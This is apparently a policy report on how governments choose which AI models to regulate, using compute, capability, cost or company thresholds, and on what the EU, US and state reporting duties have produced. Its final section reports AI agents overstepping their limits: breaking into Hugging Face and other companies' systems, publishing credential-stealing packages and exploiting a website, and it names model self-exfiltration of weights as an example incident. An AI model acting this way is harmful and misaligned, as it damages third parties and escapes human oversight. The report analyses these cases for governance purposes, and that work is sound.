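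They still think training compute is the best place to start. It is a single number that a company can calculate easily, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or the data. It is also fairly hard to manipulate. A company can lower its benchmark score without making the model much weaker, but cutting training compute and changing nothing else produces a worse model.

Compute also tracks cost. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at that level spares universities and most small firms. This protection gradually weakens, because the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

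Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold to select models for a closer look, but generally not to decide which safety measures those models need. Tests of a model's actual abilities can determine the measures afterwards, and a developer whose model proves harmless should be able to drop its precautions. Regulators use similarly crude screens elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it assesses the ecological risk in full. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, regardless of what those users do there. Bommasani and colleagues likewise treated compute as a first filter, not a measure of risk, in the 2025 California report.

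How much a compute threshold's errors matter depends on what the law requires of companies above it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if they only have to register, including too many models creates some unnecessary paperwork but tells the government much more about frontier models. This is convincing for New York's register, which holds little more than names, owners and contacts. It is less convincing for the EU's 10^25 threshold, because companies above it must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. The argument also doesn't address the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold and officials never hear of it.

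### Small models and better methods

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written when she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and pointed out that neither the Biden administration nor the EU had justified its choice of number. She argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. She also noted that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but that these problems appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

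Her main evidence was that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Size mattered less because developers had learned to choose better data and train models more skilfully.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts, while the laws' thresholds are based on training compute. A small model can take a lot of compute if its developer trains it for long enough. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22. The small models Hooker cites also came out later than the large ones they beat. Her examples are good evidence that methods improve, but they do not show that a developer at any given moment can do without compute.

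Improving methods are still a serious problem for a fixed threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if a model needed 10^26 operations in late 2023, an equally capable model would need about 4 × 10^24 by late 2026, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

The result depends heavily on the rate:

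| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes, just |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^23 | No |

At any of these rates, the model falls below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual and comes from progress across the whole field, not from a trick a company can use to evade the rule. They are right that it isn't a means of evasion, but officials who want to know about a particular danger will still miss it, even if no one meant to hide it.

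If a legislature is worried about a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the compute threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. The threshold should rise as the newest models use more compute if the worry is about those models' unknown abilities, since officials will have had time to study the older ones. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving the threshold in each direction but don't settle which way it should move.

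The EU and New York both use compute thresholds, but with different aims. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. A model can therefore drop out of the category when more capable models appear. New York defines catastrophic risk by particular dangers, and a model that could help build a weapon does not become safer when a stronger one appears. On this argument, New York has more reason than the EU to lower its threshold.

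### Capability from a larger model

A developer can also derive a capable model from one that somebody has already trained. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Other methods compress the large model itself. Maldonado writes that the resulting models inherit much of the original's behaviour "at a fraction of its cost", so two models with the same abilities may face different rules.

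New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them and adopted California's wording. In the EU, the compute used to train a parent model does not count towards the total for models distilled from it. The Commission does count the compute a company uses to generate private training data, so the total includes some of the compute used for distillation, but generating this data will usually take far less compute than training the parent did.

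The gap is narrower if the parent model is itself above the threshold and its developer is subject to the law, because that developer will have had to assess the more capable model. But officials may learn little from that assessment about the smaller model if another company made the smaller model, removed its safeguards or published its weights. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. As Sexton notes, the laws in California and New York do not explicitly give officials this power.

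According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biology models generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold set for chatbots will not cover them. Biden's order tried to cover them with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this made sense, because data quality matters more for such models and because many laboratories could afford to train one above such a low threshold.

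### Models that work while they answer

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better the longer it works. The computation it uses at this stage is called inference compute, and no threshold in the table above includes it. Hooker raised this objection in 2024, before reasoning models were common, and it now looks like the most damaging of the objections.

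*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained with less compute than the threshold might become as powerful as models above it if the user gives it enough compute when it runs. Adding inference compute to the total would not easily fix this, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. A developer could not calculate it in advance, and the same model might be covered for one customer and exempt for another.

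As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. Ansari adds that software that lets a model use tools and remember earlier work can also make it far more capable without adding to its training compute.

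A more capable model may take less compute to train than a weaker one. Epoch judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which the company had released about six months earlier. If so, a threshold between the two would have covered the older, weaker model but not the newer one. Epoch attributed the decrease to a shift of effort towards reinforcement learning, and expected later models to use more training compute again.

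Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a model has to learn to reason well before extra inference time helps it, and that it learns this largely through reinforcement learning, which New York and the EU both count toward their thresholds. Extra inference also has limited benefits for a weak model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* itself notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it. Heavy inference is also expensive, so a criminal with a small budget may not be able to pay for the performance that a developer demonstrates in a test. This last reply is much weaker for states and large companies, including the developer when it uses its own model internally.

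*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for pre-training and adding a second, lower one. Ansari thinks training compute helps identify models that may be highly capable, but that governments also need rules that apply once the models are in use. Neither the critics nor Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold is enough by itself.

### The number of models above the line

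Efficiency lets some capable models stay below a threshold, while growing budgets push more models over it. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025. That April, Epoch estimated that 2 publicly available models were above 10^26 and about 30 were above 10^25.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They expected the total compute available for AI to increase about fourfold each year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast many times with different assumptions about the size of the largest training run. Sexton and Maldonado cite separate projections by Epoch.

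| Forecast | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (90% range: 103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch, 2027, cited by Maldonado | Not given | About 30 |
| Epoch, 2030, cited by Sexton | 357 | 239 |

These figures only approximate the number of models each law will cover. Kumar and Manning include models that their developers offer only in China, for example, which neither the EU nor an American state would regulate. They warn that they may also undercount, because their data come from a list of notable models that misses some less prominent ones, and because they leave out companies that modify somebody else's model. Even at the low end of their range, a threshold meant for a few exceptional systems would cover several dozen.

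Maldonado sees this as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The growth matters less for New York's register, which lists companies rather than models. It matters more in the EU, where the duties above 10^25 apply to each model and the Commission needs staff to read what developers submit. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, made a similar point about capacity, warning that work on these models could divert people from harms that are already happening.

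### Moving the line and contesting it

Most critics want to change compute thresholds rather than abolish them. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. Kumar and Manning tested a related threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold would grow every year.

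A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would keep a small office from receiving more filings than it can handle. But a company planning a run would have to guess how large its competitors' runs will be, and competitors do not always publish those figures. A model could also escape scrutiny because a rival had trained another with much more compute, even though the first model's capabilities had not changed.

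The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add other criteria without a new act of Parliament, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. California requires an annual reassessment of its definition, which Maldonado considers too weak. She wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date. Sexton also favours a definition that federal officials can change.

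The AI Act also lets a company contest the result for its own model. Passing 10^25 creates a presumption, and the company can submit arguments against it with its notification. It has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the category, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

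This procedure works well for a model that used a lot of compute but turned out unremarkable. It also requires the company, which has the test results, to prove this. For a capable model below the threshold, the EU relies on designation. Passing the threshold normally triggers a notification, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to identify such a model without one.

### Checking what developers declare

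Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute is that outsiders can verify it, though so far outsiders mostly haven't. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that all of them rely on figures that companies report themselves. None included an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed every relevant run.

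Hooker warned in 2024 that a vague definition of FLOP would invite manipulation. The Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed this by specifying what counts, and a company that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. A clear definition helps honest companies report the right number, but it does not help officials detect false reports.

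Cloud providers' billing records are the most practical check available today, since they contain most of the data needed for the hardware calculation. But they leave out companies that train in their own data centres, and each provider's records show only part of the work of a customer that uses several providers.

Software can also recognise AI training from the pattern of power, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training. It is unknown how well this works against a company that disguises its activity. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it cannot alone distinguish training a language model from running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such a method would raise a false alarm.

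A more ambitious proposal would have the chip count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that do this, but the company designed them to find faults, and someone with control of the machine could tamper with them. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful.

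Until then, governments depend on the companies' own calculations. This is a bigger weakness in New York than in the EU, because the European Commission receives a compute figure that its staff can compare with outside estimates, while New York's disclosure statement has no field for compute. Under New York's rules, a developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26, and one that wrongly decides it has not will be missing from the register.

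## Thresholds set by capability, cost or company size

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold are mostly worried about what a model can do, and they use compute as an early proxy for it. Some laws and proposals instead base their thresholds on the model's test performance, its training cost or the size of the company. These measures differ in who takes them and how early the results are available, and most of their errors come from those differences.

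### Capability in the EU's AI Act

American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach, and laboratories test for it. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with a possible AI rule that would cover any model scoring above a set level at finding software flaws. They recommend starting with a threshold that matches a law's purpose, then checking whether it is practical.

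The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII when it considers designating a model that the compute presumption doesn't cover. According to Bommasani and colleagues, these include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost or time of training, and the energy used. The Commission can also consider benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

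Only the benchmark results measure capability. The parameters, data, cost and energy describe what went into the model, and the number of users shows how many people a failure could affect. The developer knows the inputs first, the test results after training, and the number of users only once the model is on sale. Using several kinds of criteria lets the Commission act on a model that nobody has tested well, but makes its decision harder for a company to predict.

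Some thresholds move with the best models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but acknowledge that very few systems would qualify if progress slowed. They also warn that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

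### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The American federal government has adopted a narrower capability threshold that concerns only hacking. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, in consultation with White House advisers and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

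A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

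All of this is voluntary. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement and does not require developers to register, notify or report.

Companies still have reasons to cooperate. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, find no penalty for staying out, but they think companies that do could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts. The government also has powers outside the order. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them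 off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. Although the order disclaims licensing, it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so it does not rule out another such intervention.

Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. This is true only of models the agency can obtain for itself, including any on public sale, because the order gives the NSA no power to demand a model that a company has not released.

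The framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, The Next Web reports. The White House had still not published the rest of the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep it private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

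Keeping the tests secret stops developers from tuning their models to the questions, but there is less reason to hide the threshold and the procedure. A company can calculate whether it has passed 10^26 operations, but only the government can tell it whether a model is "covered". Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

The arrangement may not stay voluntary. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

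### Why capability is hard to measure in time

The main difficulty with any capability threshold is that nobody knows whether a model meets it until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive, would probably emerge during training, when a model is hardest to assess. A duty triggered by a test result comes too late to govern how the developer chose its training data or protected the model during training.

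The result also depends on how well somebody tests the model. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a copy of a company's network. The result can change with how long the evaluator lets the model work, which tools it gets and how many copies may work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt, for example, that dozens of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model. A break-in shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator stopped too early. Weak testing therefore makes a capability threshold miss dangerous models.

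Good testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it unreleased models. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the center lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Under the June order, the NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the wider process.

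A capability threshold can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities when finding one brings new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on the large developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Government testing reduces the problem because the company does not choose what to test for, but under a voluntary scheme the company can still decide not to submit an unreleased model.

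Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that regulation at this stage is largely meant to find out which models are dangerous. A law that applies only to models already known to be dangerous can't do much to help with that. They would still consider, with caution, an extra trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. This seems the best use for a capability threshold, as an addition to one that applies earlier. Capability tests also have an advantage over compute figures because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, an outsider with access to the model can repeat them.

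### A dollar floor on training

A cost threshold is based on what the developer spent on computing power for training. The developer calculates this figure itself and can estimate it before the run, as it can with training compute.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally used a threshold of 10^26 training operations alone. Critics pointed out that as computing became cheaper, the threshold would cover far more than frontier models. A later amendment therefore limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

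The $100 million floor appealed to legislators because it allows more compute as prices fall, without any amendment. On Heim and Koessler's figures ($70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024, halving every two years), $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and buys about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026. A start-up or university could therefore train increasingly large models without being covered.

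But the cost floor makes the law more likely to miss powerful models. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, a developer could match a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 for a small fraction of that amount, and the new model would fall outside the law.

Cost is also hard to compare between companies. The same training run could cost different amounts for a developer that rents chips at the market price, one that gets a discount from an investor that owns a cloud business, and one that uses chips it bought years ago. Bommasani and colleagues count monetary cost among the measures that are difficult to calibrate across developers, and think compute may be a better measure than cost.

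New York's RAISE Act also had a cost floor of $100 million until the amendments of March 2026, which replaced it with California's definitions. The change mainly made the two states' laws more consistent. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned in 2025 that differing state definitions could leave a model covered in one state and exempt in another. A cost floor is also less necessary to protect small companies under the amended law, because its heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers. But a model now qualifies as a frontier model in New York if it is trained with a run of 10^26 operations, which would cost about $35 million in 2026 on the figures above. Its developer may have to report incidents even if it has almost no revenue.

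### Revenue and spending

Revenue is the easiest of these figures to establish because accountants already calculate it, auditors often check it, and last year's total is available before the next training run begins. California and New York count affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary.

A company's sales do not reliably indicate how powerful its models are. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very powerful model and sell nothing. In California and New York it would still be a frontier developer if it passed the compute threshold, but it would avoid the additional duties of a large frontier developer. In New York, those duties include sending the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which matter most when a laboratory does not release its best model.

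Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition avoids this problem by measuring spending. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, counting only work on broadly capable models. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that a law could use compute spending instead.

### The case for regulating the company

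The argument for regulating companies begins with the failure of compute thresholds. Around the time of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how a law should count compute if a covered model designs a successor that needs much less of it. They conclude that no one has yet found a better technical proxy.

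This part of the argument is a convincing criticism of relying on compute alone. It is weaker against the rules in California and New York, which already combine compute with duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves call this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step.

They also argue that some dangers do not come from the properties of any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that supervises its riskiest work. Two models can also be dangerous in combination, for example if one can carry out long tasks by itself and a weaker one knows unpublished details about biological weapons. An inspector who examined each model separately could miss the danger. This is the strongest part of their case, because better model tests would not solve these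 problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because drugs take years to develop and a batch seldom becomes riskier because of what the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the bank itself because failures in its own procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers resemble banks when they run their models as online services, since they can change the safeguards at any time. The comparison is much weaker for open-weight models, because supervising the company does little about copies people have already downloaded.

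They also expect companies to change more slowly than models. In 2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, few enough for legislators without technical training to follow. A law on companies would not need to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and report major decisions in between.

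This solves the problem of definition, but somebody still has to measure capability. A company can report a dangerous ability only if it has tested for it, and it may test badly or not at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these measurement problems remain. The advantage of their approach is that the law already covers the company when the problems arise, so officials can ask what it tested and how.

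A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that dangerous abilities might spread well beyond the largest developers. They write that they have no "very good answer" to how the law should deal with this, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

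Another objection is that a large company's harmless models would come under the same supervision as its dangerous ones. How much this matters depends on the duties. A company could easily answer a periodic question about whether a translation tool has dangerous abilities, but requiring it to hire auditors for that tool would be wasteful. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, from simple disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear plants, so it is unclear how large this burden would be.

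### Four invented developers

Four invented developers show how the thresholds differ in practice. The training costs use the estimate of $35 million for 10^26 operations in 2026.

- **A large laboratory** has $20 billion in revenue and spends $10 billion a year on AI research. It trained a leading model, which is very good at hacking, with 5 × 10^26 operations for $175 million.
- **A start-up** has $5 million in revenue. It distilled another company's strong model with 3 × 10^24 operations, for about $1 million, and kept most of the original's hacking ability.
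- **A university** has $3 billion in revenue, including fees and hospital income. It trained an unremarkable language model for research with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, for $42 million.
- **A drug company** has $40 billion in revenue. It trained a model on biological sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations, for $175,000. The model could help someone design a dangerous virus, but it can do nothing outside biology.

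| Trigger | Large laboratory | Start-up | University | Drug company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations (EU presumption) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| More than 10^26 operations (California and New York) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| High-impact capabilities (EU) | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| NSA's hacking tests | Probably | Probably, if the NSA tests it | No | No |
| 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs (SB 1047) | Yes | No | No | No |
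| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (California and New York) | Yes | No | Yes, but New York exempts academic research | No |
| $1 billion in AI research spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Yes | No | No | No |
| $500 million in revenue alone (a hypothetical rule) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Every trigger covers the large laboratory, so the choice between them matters little for the best-known companies.

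None of the compute, cost or company-size thresholds covers the start-up. The NSA's tests could identify its model, but only if the start-up submitted it or the agency obtained a copy. The EU's definition might cover the model for a while, but a distilled model is usually slightly weaker than its parent, so newer models could soon push it out of the category.

The compute thresholds wrongly cover the university. In the EU, it could contest the presumption using its model's ordinary test results. A $100 million cost threshold would have excluded it. Under the revenue threshold, it is a large developer if fees and hospital income count as revenue. Since New York removed its cost threshold, a university there depends on the exemption for academic research.

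The drug company's model may be the most dangerous of the four, yet the only trigger in the table that covers it is the one based on revenue alone. That trigger would also cover supermarket chains and airlines, because it has nothing to do with the model. President Biden's order, since revoked, would have covered the model through its separate threshold for biological data.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an audit. One could measure general capability and others particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They also mention letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions, which would suit the university. Somebody would still have to know that the start-up's and the drug company's models existed before testing them, and none of the American triggers in force requires either company to tell the government.

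## What reporting duties have told governments so far

A threshold determines which companies have to file. Whether the filings tell officials anything new is a separate matter, and governments now have about three years of experience with it. These are the main reporting duties so far:

| Law | What the company sends | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | Training plans, security measures and red-team results; the location and power of large computing clusters | Commerce Department | On a continuing basis, and quarterly under a rule proposed in 2024 |
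| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notice that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP or will pass it | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
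| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027.

### The federal survey, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on the largest models, those above its general or biological threshold. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre, joined by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at full speed could complete a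 run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

The hardware reports would have let officials check the model reports. If a company declared a cluster of this size but no large training run, the department would have had a reason to ask what the cluster was for. State registers have no comparable second source for checking what companies report about their models.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A company that wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used these powers to compel developers to report, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to declare each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations and any large computing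 cluster that they had or planned within six months, and then to answer the department's questions. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies.

The rule was not yet final when President Trump took office. Executive Order 14148, signed on 20 January 2025, explicitly revoked Order 14110, although accounts differ on which of Trump's orders ended the scheme. Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and undo anything that conflicted with the new policy.

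The government did not publish what companies reported under the survey, but it may still have learned from their answers, which the Defense Production Act makes confidential by default. Perhaps few developers had a finished model to report, since the first model Maldonado lists above 10^26 came out a month after the revocation. The order also covered plans and clusters, though, so companies could have had much to declare before then. The episode is weak evidence for or against reporting, but it does show that a duty resting on one president's order can disappear as soon as the next takes office.

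### Notification and incident reports in the European Union

In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's duties for these models began to apply the following month, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

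The simplest duty is to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The company can use the notification to contest the model's classification. The number of notifications and the outcomes of any challenges do not appear to be public. Article 52 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. There is no clear sign that it has published one, and legal and press accounts of its first enforcement steps do not mention a list.

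A list would be useful because outsiders could compare it with their own counts. Epoch estimated that there were about 30 such models in April 2025, so if a list had only ten, outsiders could ask why the others were missing. Some would be missing legitimately, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2025.

Incident reporting has produced more visible results. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". Signatories have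 two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for some other harms. They also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a risk report on each new model.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three companies. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reported that, according to Commission officials, both developers had informed the Commission before telling the public. This is the best example so far of developers giving a government information before it was public, and it happened before the Commission could fine anyone. The officials did not say how much earlier they had heard, so it is hard to judge whether they could have used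 the time.

Another OpenAI report is harder to assess. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German website for software developers, by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems between 11 May and 2 July 2026. The agents stored results there, left hints for later agents and in some cases tried to exploit the site's security flaws. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the case but declined to say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI filed after the researchers published their findings, the Commission may have learned little that it could not have read online.

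A duty to report also does not let officials test a model themselves. By May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models, but in both cases the company decided whether to give access.

### What counts as a serious incident

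The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group known as LawAI, argues that Article 55 relies on a definition that does not fit it. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, the drafters first wrote the AI Act for systems with a specific purpose and added the part on general-purpose models later. They did not adapt the definition of a serious incident. It still requires that the incident lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

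- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights,
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An attack on a website may lead to none of these. LawAI considers harm to property the only category that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face case, but "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects.

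The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents and give "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters as an example. A model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment is carrying out the attack, so LawAI concludes that attacks by a model count as well as attacks on one. This reading is sensible, and the Code of Practice supports it. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a company that didn't want to report could point to the text of the Act.

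A company could also argue that the Act does not cover the model. The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, after the incident started but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural reason for the incident to fall under the Act, and that once it did, OpenAI also had to report on the internal model. An attack by unreleased models alone might not have to be reported.

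LawAI cites two other incidents as evidence that the gaps matter. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that incident.

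These cases show that the EU can miss serious events, but not why. LawAI says legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. OpenAI might also have judged the RubyGems incident too minor to report, or not understood what its agents were doing until later. In the Australian case, nobody outside the company and the Commission knows whether there is a reporting gap at all.

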